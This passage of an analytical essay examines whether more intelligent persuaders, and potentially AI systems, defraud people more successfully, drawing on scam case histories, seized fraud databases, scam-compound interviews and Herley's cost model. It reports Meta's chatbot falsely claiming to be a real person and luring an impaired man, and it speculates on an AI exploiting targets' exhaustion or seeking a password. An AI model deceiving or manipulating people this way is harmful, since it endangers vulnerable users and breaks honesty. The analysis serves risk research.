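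Older people were more susceptible to the emails. Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, predicted who fell for them, but only among older people with a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Episodic memory and reasoning did not predict it. The same pattern appeared when participants judged emails in the laboratory, which is some reassurance. But only 46 participants carried the variant and both results were barely significant, so I would not rely on working memory in particular.

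*Vulnerability to Financial Scams Among Older Adults* (Beach, Czaja and colleagues, 2020) reports a result that fits the gap account better. About 500 people aged 60 and over rated the credibility of six invented scams. People who did worse on tests of memory, reasoning, speed or general knowledge found the scams more credible, as did people who were lonely, impulsive or depressed. A broad loss of ability is the simplest explanation for links with so many different abilities. But these abilities tend to decline together, so a study like this cannot easily distinguish a general loss from a specific one that accompanies it.

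The gap account also predicts that the most impaired people should be the easiest to defraud. But Ueno and colleagues found that, among 50 Japanese patients with cognitive decline, those with better cognition were more vulnerable. They suggest that people with severe impairment may not understand a scam well enough to fall for it. Sergeyev, Heller-Wight and colleagues (2026), in *Practical judgment in aging*, propose that vulnerability first rises and then falls as impairment deepens, partly because severely impaired people are less independent and have less contact with strangers.

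The Japanese result is fragile, because patients rated their own vulnerability, which is harder with severe impairment, and their answers to the original nine questions were barely consistent with each other. The idea behind it is still sensible, since a fake investment works only on someone who can follow the story, open an account and send the money. Defenders of the gap account can accept this and say that the gap helps only while the target still understands the message, which a superintelligence could easily ensure.

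A better reply is that even healthy adults lack many functions that would help against a very capable deceiver. Nobody can tell by ear that a well-made copy of a colleague's voice is fake, and few people can check a long piece of code for a hidden flaw. A persuader could also temporarily impair a target by keeping them frightened, hurried or short of sleep, as human scammers already try to do. If particular functions protect people, a superhuman persuader would look for ways to bypass or weaken those functions.

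That seems right, but the danger would then depend on what the system could fake, how long it could keep up the pressure and whether the target could check with someone else. A healthy adult who rings a colleague back on a known number is protected against a fake of that colleague's voice, however intelligent the system that made it, but a person with dementia may not think to do this.

### The Meta chatbot case

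A death in New Jersey in March 2025 shows how little machine intelligence it can take to mislead someone who has lost some of these functions. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters (2025) reconstructed the case in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, using the family's account and the chat transcript. Thongbue Wongbandue, known as Bue, was 76 and had never regained his full mental focus after a stroke in 2017. He had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife had booked a dementia screening, but the first appointment was three months away.

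Bue began chatting on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona created by Meta. The chatbot flirted with him, told him it had feelings for him and suggested meeting. Bue asked several times whether Billie was real, and the chatbot said yes. It then gave him a New York address, 123 Main Street, and a door code. He set out that evening with a suitcase, fell near a car park on the way to the train and died three days later.

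The whole conversation was about a thousand words long. It contained flattery, a false claim to be human and an address that would have made most people suspicious, none of which required planning or unusual insight into Bue. Nothing suggests that anyone meant to harm him or take his money, so this was deception without fraud. Meta's internal rules at the time did not restrict chatbots from telling users they were real people or proposing to meet them. Labels identified Billie as AI, but the first few messages pushed the main warning off the screen, and a blue check mark appeared beside the profile picture.

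Bue's family tried to stop him. His wife argued with him, put their daughter on the phone, took him on an errand and finally hid his phone. Their son called the police, who said they could not keep him at home. His family had the same cognitive advantage over him as a scammer would have, and knew him far better than the chatbot did. None of them could change his mind, so his impairment had not made him easy for everyone to persuade. It seems to have left him unable to give up a belief that he liked.

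A single case cannot establish much, especially when we don't know how many other users ignored similar invitations. The family were also at a disadvantage unrelated to intelligence, because they did not find out about Billie until they looked through his phone the next day. If they had known, a short message in her name calling off the visit might have worked better than a day of argument.

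## Case histories: how a scam is built, step by step

Unlike the chatbot that invited Bue to New York, professional fraudsters plan their scams, ordering the steps so that each one makes the next seem reasonable. Case histories are the best record of this sequence, because surveys mostly record that someone paid, and the fake-scam experiments stopped after the first request or two.

### The classic con

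The linguist David Maurer interviewed American con men for *The Big Con* (1940) and divided their most profitable schemes into ten steps. The con men find someone with money, win his confidence and introduce him to a partner, who explains a dishonest way to get rich. They let him make a profit, work out how much he can raise and send him home to fetch it. Then they take it, get him to leave quietly and make sure the police do nothing.

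In a version called the wire, the partner claimed he could delay the telegraphed racing results, so the victim could bet on a horse that had already won. The betting shop was fake and its customers were actors. The victim saw other people collect winnings and collected some himself, so thinking carefully about what he saw would only have made him more confident. He then lost the big bet through a staged misunderstanding.

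Maurer thought that dishonesty made a man a good victim and that intelligence gave him little protection, since a clever man would see the profit sooner. A victim who believed he was cheating a bookmaker also had a reason not to call the police. But Maurer learned much of this from con men, who had a strong motive to believe that their victims deserved to be cheated.

The sociologist Erving Goffman described the end of a con in *On Cooling the Mark Out* (1952). "Mark" is the con men's word for a victim. Someone who has just lost his savings may make trouble, so one of the con men sometimes stays behind to console him. Goffman pointed out that the victim has lost his belief that he is shrewd as well as his money. The consoler helps him see the loss in a way he can live with, so he goes home quietly.

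### The same con by text message

Romance-baiting scams follow much the same plan. Fraudsters call them "pig butchering" because they fatten the victim before the slaughter. For *Hello, is this Anna?*, Oak and Shafiq (2025) interviewed 26 victims aged 27 to 68 and divided the scam into seven stages. The last column of the table gives each stage's nearest equivalent in Maurer.

| Stage | What the scammers do | Nearest step in the classic con |
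|---|---|---|
| Lure | Make contact through an unexpected text, a dating app, a job board or social media | Finding the victim |
| Bond | Build a friendship or romance | Winning his confidence |
| Bait | Describe a cryptocurrency investment, often one that suits the target's financial needs | Explaining the scheme |
| Feed | Get a first, usually small, investment and show it growing in a fake app | Letting him make a profit |
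| Squeeze | Press for as much as the target can raise | Sending him home for the money |
| Cut | Block withdrawals, demand "taxes" or fees, then disappear | Taking the money and getting rid of him |
| Encore | Return as police officers who can recover the money, or who threaten the victim with charges | None |

Defrauding the same victim again is the opposite of what Goffman described. Con men in 1940 wanted the victim to go away because he knew their faces. A fraudster in another country has less to fear from an angry victim, so he can try again.

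The rest of the plan has survived without the betting shop and the actors, which is some evidence that much of the scam's success comes from its structure. The evidence is not strong, because the stages are broad enough to fit many kinds of persuasion, including honest selling. Oak and Shafiq also interviewed only people who had gone through the scam. Targets who lost interest at the bait stage might have described a much clumsier performance. In *Fake it till you make it*, Asyalı et al. (2026) built a stage model of the same scams from the manuals that scammers use.

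### Why the steps might work

The best-known psychological explanation is the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo published in 1986. "Elaboration" means thinking about the content of a message. People with the time and motivation to do so take the "central route" and judge the arguments. People who are rushed, distracted or upset tend to take the "peripheral route" and judge by cues such as a badge number or a confident voice. On this model, a fraudster with a weak story benefits from frightening or hurrying the target.

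According to the closely related heuristic-systematic model, people stop checking once they feel as sure as they want to be. If so, a scammer only has to reassure the target enough that they stop checking, even if some doubts remain.

Both models have some evidence behind them. *Theoretical basis and occurrence of internet fraud victimisation* (2023), a review of 17 studies, found broad agreement that quick, intuitive processing is associated with falling for online fraud and that systematic processing helps people detect it. In one study, quick processing doubled the likelihood of falling for phishing by email or on Facebook. The studies mostly used simulated attacks, though, and according to the review, real fraud may work differently.

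A romance-baiting scam is a difficult case for these models because it gives the target weeks to think. Someone who studies the fake app every evening is paying close attention to false evidence. The same review describes a theory of deception that fits this better, dividing detection into noticing something odd, suspecting a trick, testing the suspicion and reaching an overall judgement. In Grazioli's 2004 experiment with 80 business students on a trading website, skill at the testing step strongly distinguished those who detected the deception from those who did not. A scammer who controls what the target can test therefore makes the most useful step ineffective.

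Monica Whitty's scammers' persuasive techniques model (2013) describes what happens to the victim of a romance scam over time. In the sequence she set out in a later paper, the scammer creates an attractive dating profile, grows close to the target and asks for a small sum to deal with a crisis. More crises follow, with larger requests, until the target discovers the truth. Each payment makes it harder to refuse the next request, because refusing would mean admitting that the earlier money had gone to a liar. Psychologists call this the sunk cost effect. People often let money or effort they can't get back affect their next decision, even though it shouldn't.

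### Charlotte Cowles: one afternoon

On 31 October 2023, Charlotte Cowles, a financial-advice columnist, put $50,000 in cash in a shoe box and passed it through the window of a car outside her home in Brooklyn. She described the day in New York magazine's *The Day I Put $50000 in a Shoe Box* (2024).

Cowles got the first call at about 12:30 p.m., apparently from Amazon. According to Deseret News, a woman who called herself Krista asked about $8,000 of computers and tablets bought on Cowles's account. Cowles looked at her order history and found no such purchase. Krista said the purchase was on a business account that someone else must have opened in Cowles's name, and suggested she check her bank accounts, which were also in order.

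Cowles had now made two sensible checks, and neither could have exposed the scam. Her own accounts would look normal whether a thief had opened accounts she didn't know about or Krista was lying, so checking the same places more carefully would not have helped her.

Krista passed her to "Calvin Mitchell" of the Federal Trade Commission, who gave a badge number. He told her that criminals had registered 22 bank accounts, nine vehicles and four properties in her name, and that she faced arrest warrants in two states. He asked how much money she had, and she said about $80,000. He then handed her over to "Michael Sarano" of the CIA.

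The callers isolated her early by telling her to say nothing to the police, a lawyer or her husband. Clark (2024) reports in *Finance columnist goes viral after admitting to being scammed out of $50,000* that they made her fear her husband was behind the identity theft. Her brother and her best friend were both lawyers, and either could probably have ended the scam with one text. Sarano told her that contacting a lawyer would make her "noncooperative" and lead to a raid on her home.

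The request for money came late and was presented as help. Sarano said the government would freeze her accounts and asked how much cash she would need to live on for a year. She suggested $50,000 herself. A news story in the Minster Community Post quotes her as saying that she had not been able to see the angle, since nobody had asked her for money. She already had the cash in her flat when the man on the phone offered to keep it safe.

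Saul Kassin, a psychologist who studies coerced confessions, told Cowles that people who want compliance lead their target through small steps, each a little further from what the target knows to be true. Her afternoon fits this pattern well. She answered a question about a purchase, which led her to confirm her address and then to disclose her savings, and only the last steps involved cash.

She did meet one outsider, a bank teller who gave her a written warning about scams, but she withdrew the money anyway (Marketplace, 2024). The caller had also prepared for this meeting by forbidding her to tell the bank what the cash was for, according to a passage of her essay quoted in Mediaite's *‘Financial Advice’ Columnist Admits She Fell For Scam That Cost Her $50,000*.

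After the handover, the scammers texted her a picture of a Treasury cheque for $50,000 and promised to deliver the original in the morning. This reassurance resembles the role of Goffman's consoler, though it worked for only a few hours. That night she realised what had happened, told her husband and called the police. She also considered keeping the scam secret because she feared for her professional reputation.

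It is hard to tell how talented these callers were. Cowles thought that what convinced her was probably hearing them read out her Social Security number, but the police told her that such details are available online, some of them for sale. Skepchick's hostile commentary, *Lessons from the Lady Who Gave Scammers $50k*, points out that Cowles mentions only the last four digits in one place and the whole number in another. A confident caller might read out four digits and let her assume he had the rest. The commentary also criticizes her for publishing neither the recording she made nor the badge photograph. That is no reason to think she invented the story, but she was recalling a very frightening day and may misremember what persuaded her.

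### Shan Hanes: eight weeks

Shan Hanes was chief executive of Heartland Tri-State Bank in Elkhart, Kansas. Between May and July 2023, he transferred $47.1 million of the bank's money to a cryptocurrency wallet in 11 transactions. The bank failed. Hanes pleaded guilty to embezzlement, and a judge sentenced him to 293 months in prison (Federal Reserve OIG, *Former CEO of Failed Bank Sentenced to Prison*, 2024). According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the bank's investors lost about $9 million, and the FBI recovered about $8 million of the stolen funds.

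Stephen Cyrus of the FBI said in a statement quoted by Banking Dive that Hanes's "idea to get rich quick" was really a pig-butchering scheme, and that part of Hanes's job had been to spot scams. Hanes must have known far more than most people about fraud and wire transfers. His case shows even better than Cowles's that expertise can do little to help someone who wants the offer to be real.

His transfers averaged $4.3 million, so any gradual build-up probably happened before he touched the bank's money. How the scammers won his confidence or hurried him is much less clear than in Cowles's case, because an embezzlement prosecution has to show where the money went, but not what anyone said to the embezzler beforehand.

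Sunk cost probably mattered a great deal, and not only as an error of reasoning. After the first transfer, Hanes had stolen money he could not replace. He faced ruin if he stopped, but if he sent more and the investment turned out to be real, he could put everything back before anyone noticed. A person in that position may knowingly take a very poor gamble, as a failing trader does when he doubles his bets. The theft would also have isolated him without any effort from the scammers, because a friend he asked about the investment might have asked where the money came from. Maurer's victims, who thought they were cheating a bookmaker, had the same difficulty.

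Hanes's case is the closest of these to the AI threat model, because strangers got a trusted insider to misuse his authority and wreck the institution he ran. But any other bank chief who hoped to get rich would have served the scammers just as well.

### A "digital arrest" and a fake meeting

Ruchika Tandon, a 44-year-old neurologist at a leading hospital in Lucknow, India, lost 28 million rupees (roughly $300,000) to scammers in August 2024. She told ETV Bharat that a man claiming to be from the telecoms regulator called about 22 complaints of harassing messages from her number, then connected her to a second supposed official. According to NDTV's *Top UP Doctor Kept Under "Digital House Arrest" For 6 Days*, the scammers posed as officers of India's Central Bureau of Investigation and tied her to a money-laundering case involving the owner of an airline. The National's *'Digital arrest'*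 (2025) describes almost constant calls over eight days, while NDTV reports six days. *The Scammers’ Psychological Warfare* recounts that the callers made her take leave from work and kept her under constant surveillance. She emptied her bank accounts, mutual funds, pension and life insurance.

The engineering firm Arup lost about HK$200 million ($25.6 million) in early 2024 through an employee in its Hong Kong office. He at first suspected phishing when an email apparently from the company's British office mentioned a confidential transaction, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam* (2024). Then he joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like colleagues, and put his doubts aside. The police told Hong Kong Free Press (2024) that everyone else on the call was a deepfake made from video and audio on YouTube. He made 15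 transfers and discovered the fraud only when he checked with the company, Fortune (2024) reports.

This employee noticed a suspicious email, as security training recommends, but then accepted a test that the scammers had designed. AI gave the scammers familiar faces and voices, which would have been convincing even if the words were dull. The case is good evidence that AI can fake the signs people trust, but little evidence of whether it can argue better than a person.

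| Element | Cowles | Hanes | Tandon | Arup employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretext | Stolen identity | Cryptocurrency investment | Harassing messages, then money laundering | Confidential company payment |
| Authority | Amazon, FTC, CIA | Unclear | Telecoms regulator, federal police | Finance chief and colleagues |
| Isolation | Orders to tell nobody | His own theft, probably | Leave from work, constant surveillance | The demand for confidentiality |
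| Urgency | Threat of a raid, cash needed that day | Unclear | Fear of arrest | Unclear |
| Small steps | Hours of questions before any cash | 11 large transfers | One account after another | 15 transfers |
| Sunk cost | Slight, as she paid once | Strong | Likely, as she kept paying | Slight, as he saw no loss |
| Who could have stopped it | Husband, brother, bank teller | Anyone at the bank who questioned the transfers | Colleagues, family, her banks | Head office, by phone |

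The victims were a financial journalist, a bank chief, a hospital specialist and an employee trusted with very large payments, so it is not only foolish or impaired people who comply. Nothing suggests that the scammers had unusual minds. They were human fraudsters who succeeded with a good script, some bought or borrowed data and, in Hong Kong, imitation software. A persuader therefore does not need to be much more intelligent than the target, which makes persuasion by AI easier to take seriously as a danger. But these cases don't support the proportional claim, because none of them shows a cleverer scammer doing better than a duller one.

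Cases like these also can't supply a success rate. Thousands of people may have heard the same story as Cowles and hung up, and magazines don't publish their accounts. Isolation appears in every column of the table, but that doesn't show the scams would have failed without it. Testing this would require running the same scam on similar people without isolating them. Buying a house also involves authority, deadlines, a series of small steps and sunk cost, so finding these elements in a successful fraud doesn't prove that they caused the payment.

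### The wrong moment

Some victims may differ from the people who hung up mainly in what they were doing when the phone rang. For *Consumer Experiences with Gift Card Payment Scams*, DeLiema, Volker and Worley (2023) interviewed 27 people who had experienced scams in which the fraudster has the target buy gift cards and read out the codes. Some were busy at work when the scammer reached them, had just woken up, or were rushing to an appointment. Others were short of money or under the influence of drugs. Victims interviewed by Which? also described stress and tiredness.

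The elaboration likelihood model predicts this, but the interviews can't confirm it without a base rate. Suppose half of all victims were in a hurry when the scammer called. If people are in a hurry for a quarter of the day, and calls arrive evenly, a call at a hurried moment is three times as likely to succeed as one at a calm moment. If people are in a hurry for half the day, hurrying makes no difference. Nobody asked people who had refused a scam whether they had been in a hurry too.

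*The Scammers' Psychological Warfare* describes Daniel, a 46-year-old dentist who was driving in his home town when his phone showed a call from the local police. The caller said he had missed jury duty and would be arrested unless he paid $400 in Apple gift cards. Daniel had received a jury summons a month earlier and forgotten about it. A scammer who tells the same story to enough people will eventually reach someone who has missed jury duty, but to Daniel the call must have seemed too accurate to be a guess.

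Human scammers can rarely wait for a stranger to have a bad moment, so they create one, as Cowles's callers did with their warnings about raids and arrest. An AI system with one chosen target could not count on happening to reach her at a bad moment, but if it talked to her every day, it could notice when she was exhausted and ask for something then.

Daniel bought the first cards, read out the codes and went back into the shop for another $400. This time a sales clerk pulled him aside, told him to hang up and said it might be a scam. Cowles's bank teller had given her much the same message on paper, without success. According to *Consumer experiences with gift card payment scams*, shop staff who refused to sell the cards did more to prevent losses than those who questioned the buyer. Questioning may fail because the scammer is often still on the line and can tell the frightened customer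 what to say.

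## Fraudsters' records, scripts and costs

Victims can't tell researchers how many other people heard the same story and refused, or whether a more persuasive fraudster would have taken more. Fraudsters have reason to track both, because wasted conversations cost them money. Some run customer databases, write scripts for their staff and decide which targets to drop. Investigators have seized a few of these databases, and people who worked in scam operations have told researchers how the work is organised.

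### Four seized customer databases

US postal inspectors seized databases of victims' payments from four mail-fraud businesses that operated between 1999 and 2018. Two of the businesses sold psychic readings, and the other two promised sweepstakes or lottery winnings. All four used the kind of software honest companies use to track customers. For *Fraud victimization across the lifespan* (2024), DeLiema and colleagues merged the databases into one record of 1.33 million Americans who had paid.

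Such databases record a payment even if the victim forgets it, denies it or still believes in the prize, so they include victims whom surveys miss. They also cover the same people for years, so they show how often victims pay again.

Most victims paid more than once. The full report on the project, *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention* (Langton, Preble and colleagues, 2023), records 11.9 million payments worth $347 million. The 38% of victims who paid only once supplied 3% of the money, while the 9% who paid more than 20 times supplied 62%. Victims in that 9% made an average of 59 payments totaling $1,771.

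The businesses made this money by asking the same people again and again, with little increase in the amount. Sweepstakes victims sent $24 on average the first time and about the same after 20 payments. Psychic customers' average payment rose from $20 to $32 the second time, then slowly to about $37. There was little of the escalation seen in romance scams, where the requests grow. But payments became more frequent, with the average gap falling from 201 days to 20. Part of that fall is a selection effect, because only people who pay often reach a twenty-first payment. The businesses may also have written more often to their best customers.

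About 10% of victims paid both a psychic and a sweepstakes business. That is far more overlap than chance would produce, so the low percentage is weak evidence that different scams catch different people. The United States has about 250 million adults. If paying one kind of business had no bearing on paying the other, only two or three thousand people would have paid both, but close to 140,000 did. Almost any letter would probably have persuaded some of them. But fraudsters also rent and sell each other lists of people who have paid, so anyone who answered one letter was likely to receive many more.

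Victims in their 70s and 80s were 9% more likely to pay again than victims in their 50s, and those aged 18 to 29 were 24% less likely. The National Institute of Justice's *Insights Into Mail Fraud Come From Scammers' Own Records* (2025) calls it a "definitive conclusion" that older victims suffered more incidents and lost more. That is right for these four scams, but it doesn't show that older people are easier to persuade, because the databases list only people who paid. The institute points out that nobody knows whether the businesses sent more letters to older people. Without data on who received letters, it is also impossible to calculate a compliance rate.

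Even without a compliance rate, the databases help show how much skill mattered. A printed letter can't be adjusted to answer a reader's doubts, so quick thinking had little to do with the $347 million once the letters were written. The quality of the writing may have mattered, but the Exeter psychologists got much the same response to eight versions of a prize letter.

Warnings didn't stop many regular payers either. Langton and colleagues arranged for the postal inspectors to warn households that had recently mailed money to a scammer. Over the following months, 28.6% of the households without a warning paid again, compared with 23.5% of those that received a letter and several follow-up mailings. Some who kept paying may never have read the warnings, but those who did can't have needed an especially skilled writer to persuade them.

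### Victims who never complained

Company records also exist for other kinds of fraud. Raval (2021), in *Who is Victimized by Fraud?*, used victim data from 23 Federal Trade Commission cases. The companies sold, among other things, weight-loss pills, worthless business coaching, student debt relief and software to remove viruses that didn't exist. Raval matched the victims to their postal districts and compared victim rates across communities.

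These data include people who never complained. In surveys that Anderson analysed, victims complained to someone beyond family and friends in only about 45% of instances. Raval (2019), in *Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?*, found higher complaint rates in more educated communities. In the 23 cases, however, victim rates were lower in communities with more college graduates.

Both can be true. Suppose 80 people in a university town lose money and half of them complain, while 100 people in a factory town of the same size lose money and a quarter of them complain. The authorities will receive 40 complaints from the university town and 25 from the factory town, and will think graduates are easier to fool.

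The result for education counts against the view, which Hanoch and colleagues favour, that educated people are defrauded more often. However, the data describe districts rather than individuals, so the victims in a district with few graduates could still be its graduates. Victim rates also depend on both exposure and susceptibility, and these companies chose whom to approach. One targeted former students of for-profit colleges who were struggling with their loans, and another advertised holidays on Spanish-language radio and television. Victim rates were higher in richer, older, more urban and more heavily black communities, which could also reflect where the companies advertised.

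At least one of the 23 companies hardly needed to persuade anybody. Ideal Financial Solutions bought payday loan applications and used the bank details in them to take money from the applicants' accounts. The judgment against it was $43 million.

### Inside the scam compounds

Conversation matters much more in romance-baiting than in mail fraud, so a gifted talker should have a better chance to stand out. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 145 insiders from the industry in Southeast Asia between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors whom criminal syndicates had forced to work in guarded compounds. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

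Gressel and colleagues divide the work into three stages: hook, line and sinker. Hook workers find targets, line workers build trust over weeks or months, and sinker workers take the money. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on the hook and the line. The remaining 13%, or about 40 people, covered management, money laundering and computer systems as well as the sinker, so probably fewer than 40 talked victims into large payments. The paper's abstract applies the 87% to scam labour in general, but one division is limited evidence for that.

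Operators use the hook mostly to sort targets. They send "wrong number" texts or write from dating profiles, which they set up with bought identities for $70 to $100. One trafficking victim from Malaysia described having to learn each target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience within the first few conversations. The team then decided whether to continue with the target. Operators dropped people who had little money, seldom replied, kept raising doubts or failed to warm to them.

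Operators work from playbooks that cover what to say, how to answer objections and how to keep up a false identity. The same Malaysian worker said they "just had to copy and paste", though they also received long training in giving the target "emotional value" and in the Enneagram, a personality test. The false identities also save effort. One survivor had played a successful woman in the beauty business, a trade the gang chose because most men wouldn't ask about it in detail.

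Once the target trusts the operator, the operator has to hand the conversation to a senior colleague, who introduces the fake investment platform. The platform doesn't have to be sophisticated. A worker in Cambodia heard from a team leader that a copy, with its source code, cost a little over $200 on a Chinese shopping site.

### Scripts and senior closers

The scripts are fairly strong evidence that building trust doesn't take unusual talent. New operators start without experience, and many are there against their will. If a gifted talker brought in ten times as much as an ordinary one, a syndicate would make more money by hiring fewer people and paying them well than by using frightened people who copy and paste.

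Early sorting further weakens the case that fraudsters succeed through talent. An operator who drops anyone who keeps raising doubts never has to persuade a determined sceptic. His success shows that a routine works on people who are lonely, have money and don't ask many questions.

But a script can take a great deal of skill to write. Someone had to discover which stories work, and senior staff in the compounds keep refining them. A beginner who has memorised a chess opening can play the first ten moves as well as a grandmaster, until the opponent makes a move that isn't in the book. Scripts therefore show that each operator needs little skill, but the operation as a whole may still need a lot.

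The sinker fits the chess comparison, since fraudsters evidently think ability matters at this stage. In all 145 accounts, insiders said that senior specialists took over for the final extraction. Gressel and colleagues explain that this stage calls for improvisation, close attention to the target's emotions and quick answers to resistance, and that a mistake could waste weeks of preparation.

They may be right even if ability doesn't matter very much. Suppose a target is ready to invest $50,000, and a senior closer raises the chance of payment from 50% to 60% (these numbers are invented). The closer adds $5,000 per target on average. Suppose also that one hook conversation in 1,000 eventually leads to such a payment, so each is worth $50 on average. An operator who doubled that success rate would add only $50 per conversation. A sensible manager would therefore put the best people on the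 sinker, even though their proportional advantage is much smaller there.

Managers have other reasons for keeping the last stage to themselves. Senior staff also run the fake platform, invent the transactions and launder the proceeds, and a trafficked worker with access to a victim's money might steal it or tip the victim off. Most of the people interviewed had worked below that level, so they would have seen little of how the closers talked.

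A list of takings by operator, for operators using the same script on similar targets, would settle how much more the best closers take than the average ones. Syndicates that set quotas presumably keep such lists, but Gressel and colleagues don't report one, so the interviews can't show the difference.

### What the compounds use AI for

From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues asked insiders about AI. All 34 people they interviewed in this period said operators used ChatGPT in their daily work. Managers told staff to avoid Chinese models for fear the government was watching, and 30 of the 34 described using software that hides a computer's location to reach ChatGPT.

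Operators used AI to polish their tone, translate messages and draft replies based on the conversation so far. An operator might paste in a rough message and ask for it in the style of an upper-class professional. Translation let operators target people who spoke Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese, French or Italian. Operators also routinely made brief video calls with a swapped face. A smaller share of insiders described trials in which AI varied the opening messages or helped one operator keep up several conversations at once.

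Most of this helps a poor writer write as well as a competent one. It lets scammers reach more people and keep a false identity consistent, which could increase their takings substantially without making anyone more persuasive than a fluent human scammer.

In 2024 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues had no reports of AI running the whole line, let alone a complete scam, even though an AI partner outdid human ones in their seven-day chat experiment. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because forced labour was still cheaper than paying an AI company for each use of its models. The researchers expect this to change as AI gets cheaper and police raid more compounds, since software needs no dormitories or guards, but they expect humans to keep the sinker for longer.

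If they are right, syndicates will replace the least skilled work first. We would then learn a lot from the spread of AI through the compounds about what conversation costs, but little about whether AI can outdo a good closer.

### Why a crude email can pay

Scammers' costs may also explain why some scams seem too clumsy to fool anyone. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) examines emails that promise a share of a West African fortune. On a website that collects scam emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named a different West African country. By then many people associated Nigeria with this fraud, and scammers could easily have named a country outside West Africa.

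Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that the absurd story helps the scammer by putting off sceptics before they reply. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but each person who replies takes up hours of correspondence, and that time is wasted if they have doubts and drop out.

The model uses the following quantities. The values on the right are invented for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
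|---|---|---|
| N | People who receive the email | 1,000,000 |
| M | Viable targets, who will pay if the scammer pursues them | 100 |
| d = M/N | Density of viable targets | 0.0001 |
| G | Net gain from each viable target pursued | $2,000 |
| C | Cost of pursuing a target who never pays | $20 |
| tp | Share of viable targets whom the scammer pursues | Depends on the email |
| fp | Share of everyone else whom the scammer pursues | Depends on the email |

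The letters tp and fp stand for true and false positive rates, terms that Herley takes from the study of detection. If the scammer pursues everyone who replies, the expected return is

E{R} = (d · tp · G − (1 − d) · fp · C) · N

Suppose a plausible email draws replies from 50% of viable targets and 1% of everyone else. The scammer gains $2,000 from each of 50 victims, or $100,000. But 9,999 other people also reply, and at $20 each they cost about $200,000, so the campaign loses about $100,000.

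A crude email draws replies from only 30% of viable targets and 0.01% of everyone else. The fraudster takes $60,000 from 30 victims and spends about $2,000 on 100 false leads. The profit, about $58,000, is far higher even though the crude email finds fewer victims.

Herley also derives the point at which a scammer should stop widening the appeal:

dtp/dfp = ((1 − d)/d) · (C/G)

The left-hand side is the rate at which tp rises as fp rises. A more plausible email increases profit as long as each extra victim comes with fewer than G/C extra false leads, or 100 in this example. Switching from the crude email to the plausible one adds 20 victims and about 9,900 false leads, or 495 for each extra victim.

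A scammer with very few possible victims has to be especially selective. In one of Herley's calculations, making viable targets ten times rarer reduces the number he can profitably find by a factor of about a thousand. He could avoid this loss by getting better at telling viable targets from the rest, but learning to do so takes many examples of victims, and he has few.

The model explains how a crude email could make money, but Herley has no data showing that crude emails do. *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?*, a commentary on the paper, makes this objection and offers a more ordinary explanation. Beginners may send most of the Nigerian emails because the format is easy and familiar, and may mostly fail, while a few better scammers earn more with other stories. Counting emails can't show which explanation is right, because failed and successful emails look the same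 in a collection.

Even if Herley is right, a clumsy opening doesn't mean the scammer lacks skill. Herley thinks the fraud takes inventiveness and skill in manipulation, mostly after the first reply. The crude email reduces the number of people the scammer has to use that skill on.

### When conversation becomes cheap

Suppose AI handles the correspondence and a false lead costs $0.20 instead of $20. The plausible email still draws 9,999 false leads, but they cost only about $2,000.

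| Email | Victims | False leads | Profit at $20 per false lead | Profit at $0.20 per false lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 50 | 9,999 | About −$100,000 | About $98,000 |
| Crude | 30 | 100 | About $58,000 | About $60,000 |

The plausible email becomes the better choice once a false lead costs less than about $4. At $0.20 per false lead, the scammer could hold a conversation with all million people and just about break even.

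In this example, cheaper conversation therefore raises the number of victims from 30 to 50, although the AI is no more persuasive than the human it replaced. M, the number of people who will pay if pursued, is still 100, but the scammer can now afford to look for more of them. A more persuasive system would increase M.

The compounds fit the model fairly well. Unlike the Nigerian email, a "wrong number" text could come from anyone and puts off almost nobody. Because forced labour costs syndicates little, they can start with a plausible message and identify likely victims in the conversations that follow. If AI becomes even cheaper than this labour, they will have less reason to drop people who are slow to reply or keep raising doubts. Many sceptics who now get a few messages would then get months of attention, and nobody knows how well they would resist.

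Cheap conversation also weakens a defence Herley suggests, which is to flood scammers with replies from people who will never pay. Some volunteers already do this for fun. If each false lead costs the scammer $20, 2,900 of them would wipe out the $58,000 profit from the crude email. At $0.20 each, they would cost the scammer $580.

Low costs would help much less against a single target. An AI system that needed one particular engineer's password could keep trying for years, but it would still have to find something that persuaded her.

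### Whether clever salespeople sell more

Herley's model takes the number of viable targets as given, and the compounds haven't published figures on how much money they take from victims. Legitimate businesses measure how much each salesperson sells, and psychologists have compared those figures with intelligence test scores. *A Metaanalytic Review of Predictors of Job-Performance for Salespeople* (Vinchur et al., 1998) combined earlier studies of this kind and analyzed supervisors' ratings separately from objective measures of sales.

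General cognitive ability had a correlation of 0.40 with managers' ratings of salespeople but only 0.04 with sales. Squaring these correlations shows that ability accounted for about 16% of the variation in ratings and less than 0.2% in sales. Managers apparently rated more intelligent salespeople higher even though they sold about as much as their colleagues.

Personality predicted sales much better, with correlations of 0.41 for achievement (a part of conscientiousness) and 0.26 for potency (a part of extraversion). The achievement correlation fits the sceptics' view that good sellers succeed largely by making many attempts, though ambitious people may also prepare better or listen more carefully.

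This is some of the most direct evidence against the proportional claim within the human range, because it compares persuaders of different ability by what their customers did. But it has several weaknesses. Sales figures also depend on the product and the territory, which hides real differences between salespeople. Companies may reject the least able applicants, which narrows the range of ability being compared. And an honest salesperson often has something the customer wants, whereas a swindler has to make up for not having it.

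An average near zero can also hide two opposite effects. *When Intelligence Is (Dys)Functional for Achieving Sales Performance (2008)* found in two samples of salespeople that the value of intelligence depended on social competence. Among socially competent people, those with high mental ability sold the most, but high ability combined with low social competence went with the worst sales of all. Perhaps clever people who misread customers talk over their heads or lose sales by arguing with them.

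If that pattern holds more widely, greater intelligence would make an AI system more persuasive only if it could also read people well. Language models are already good at sounding attentive, so the condition may not be hard to meet.

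## Experiments that set AI against human persuaders

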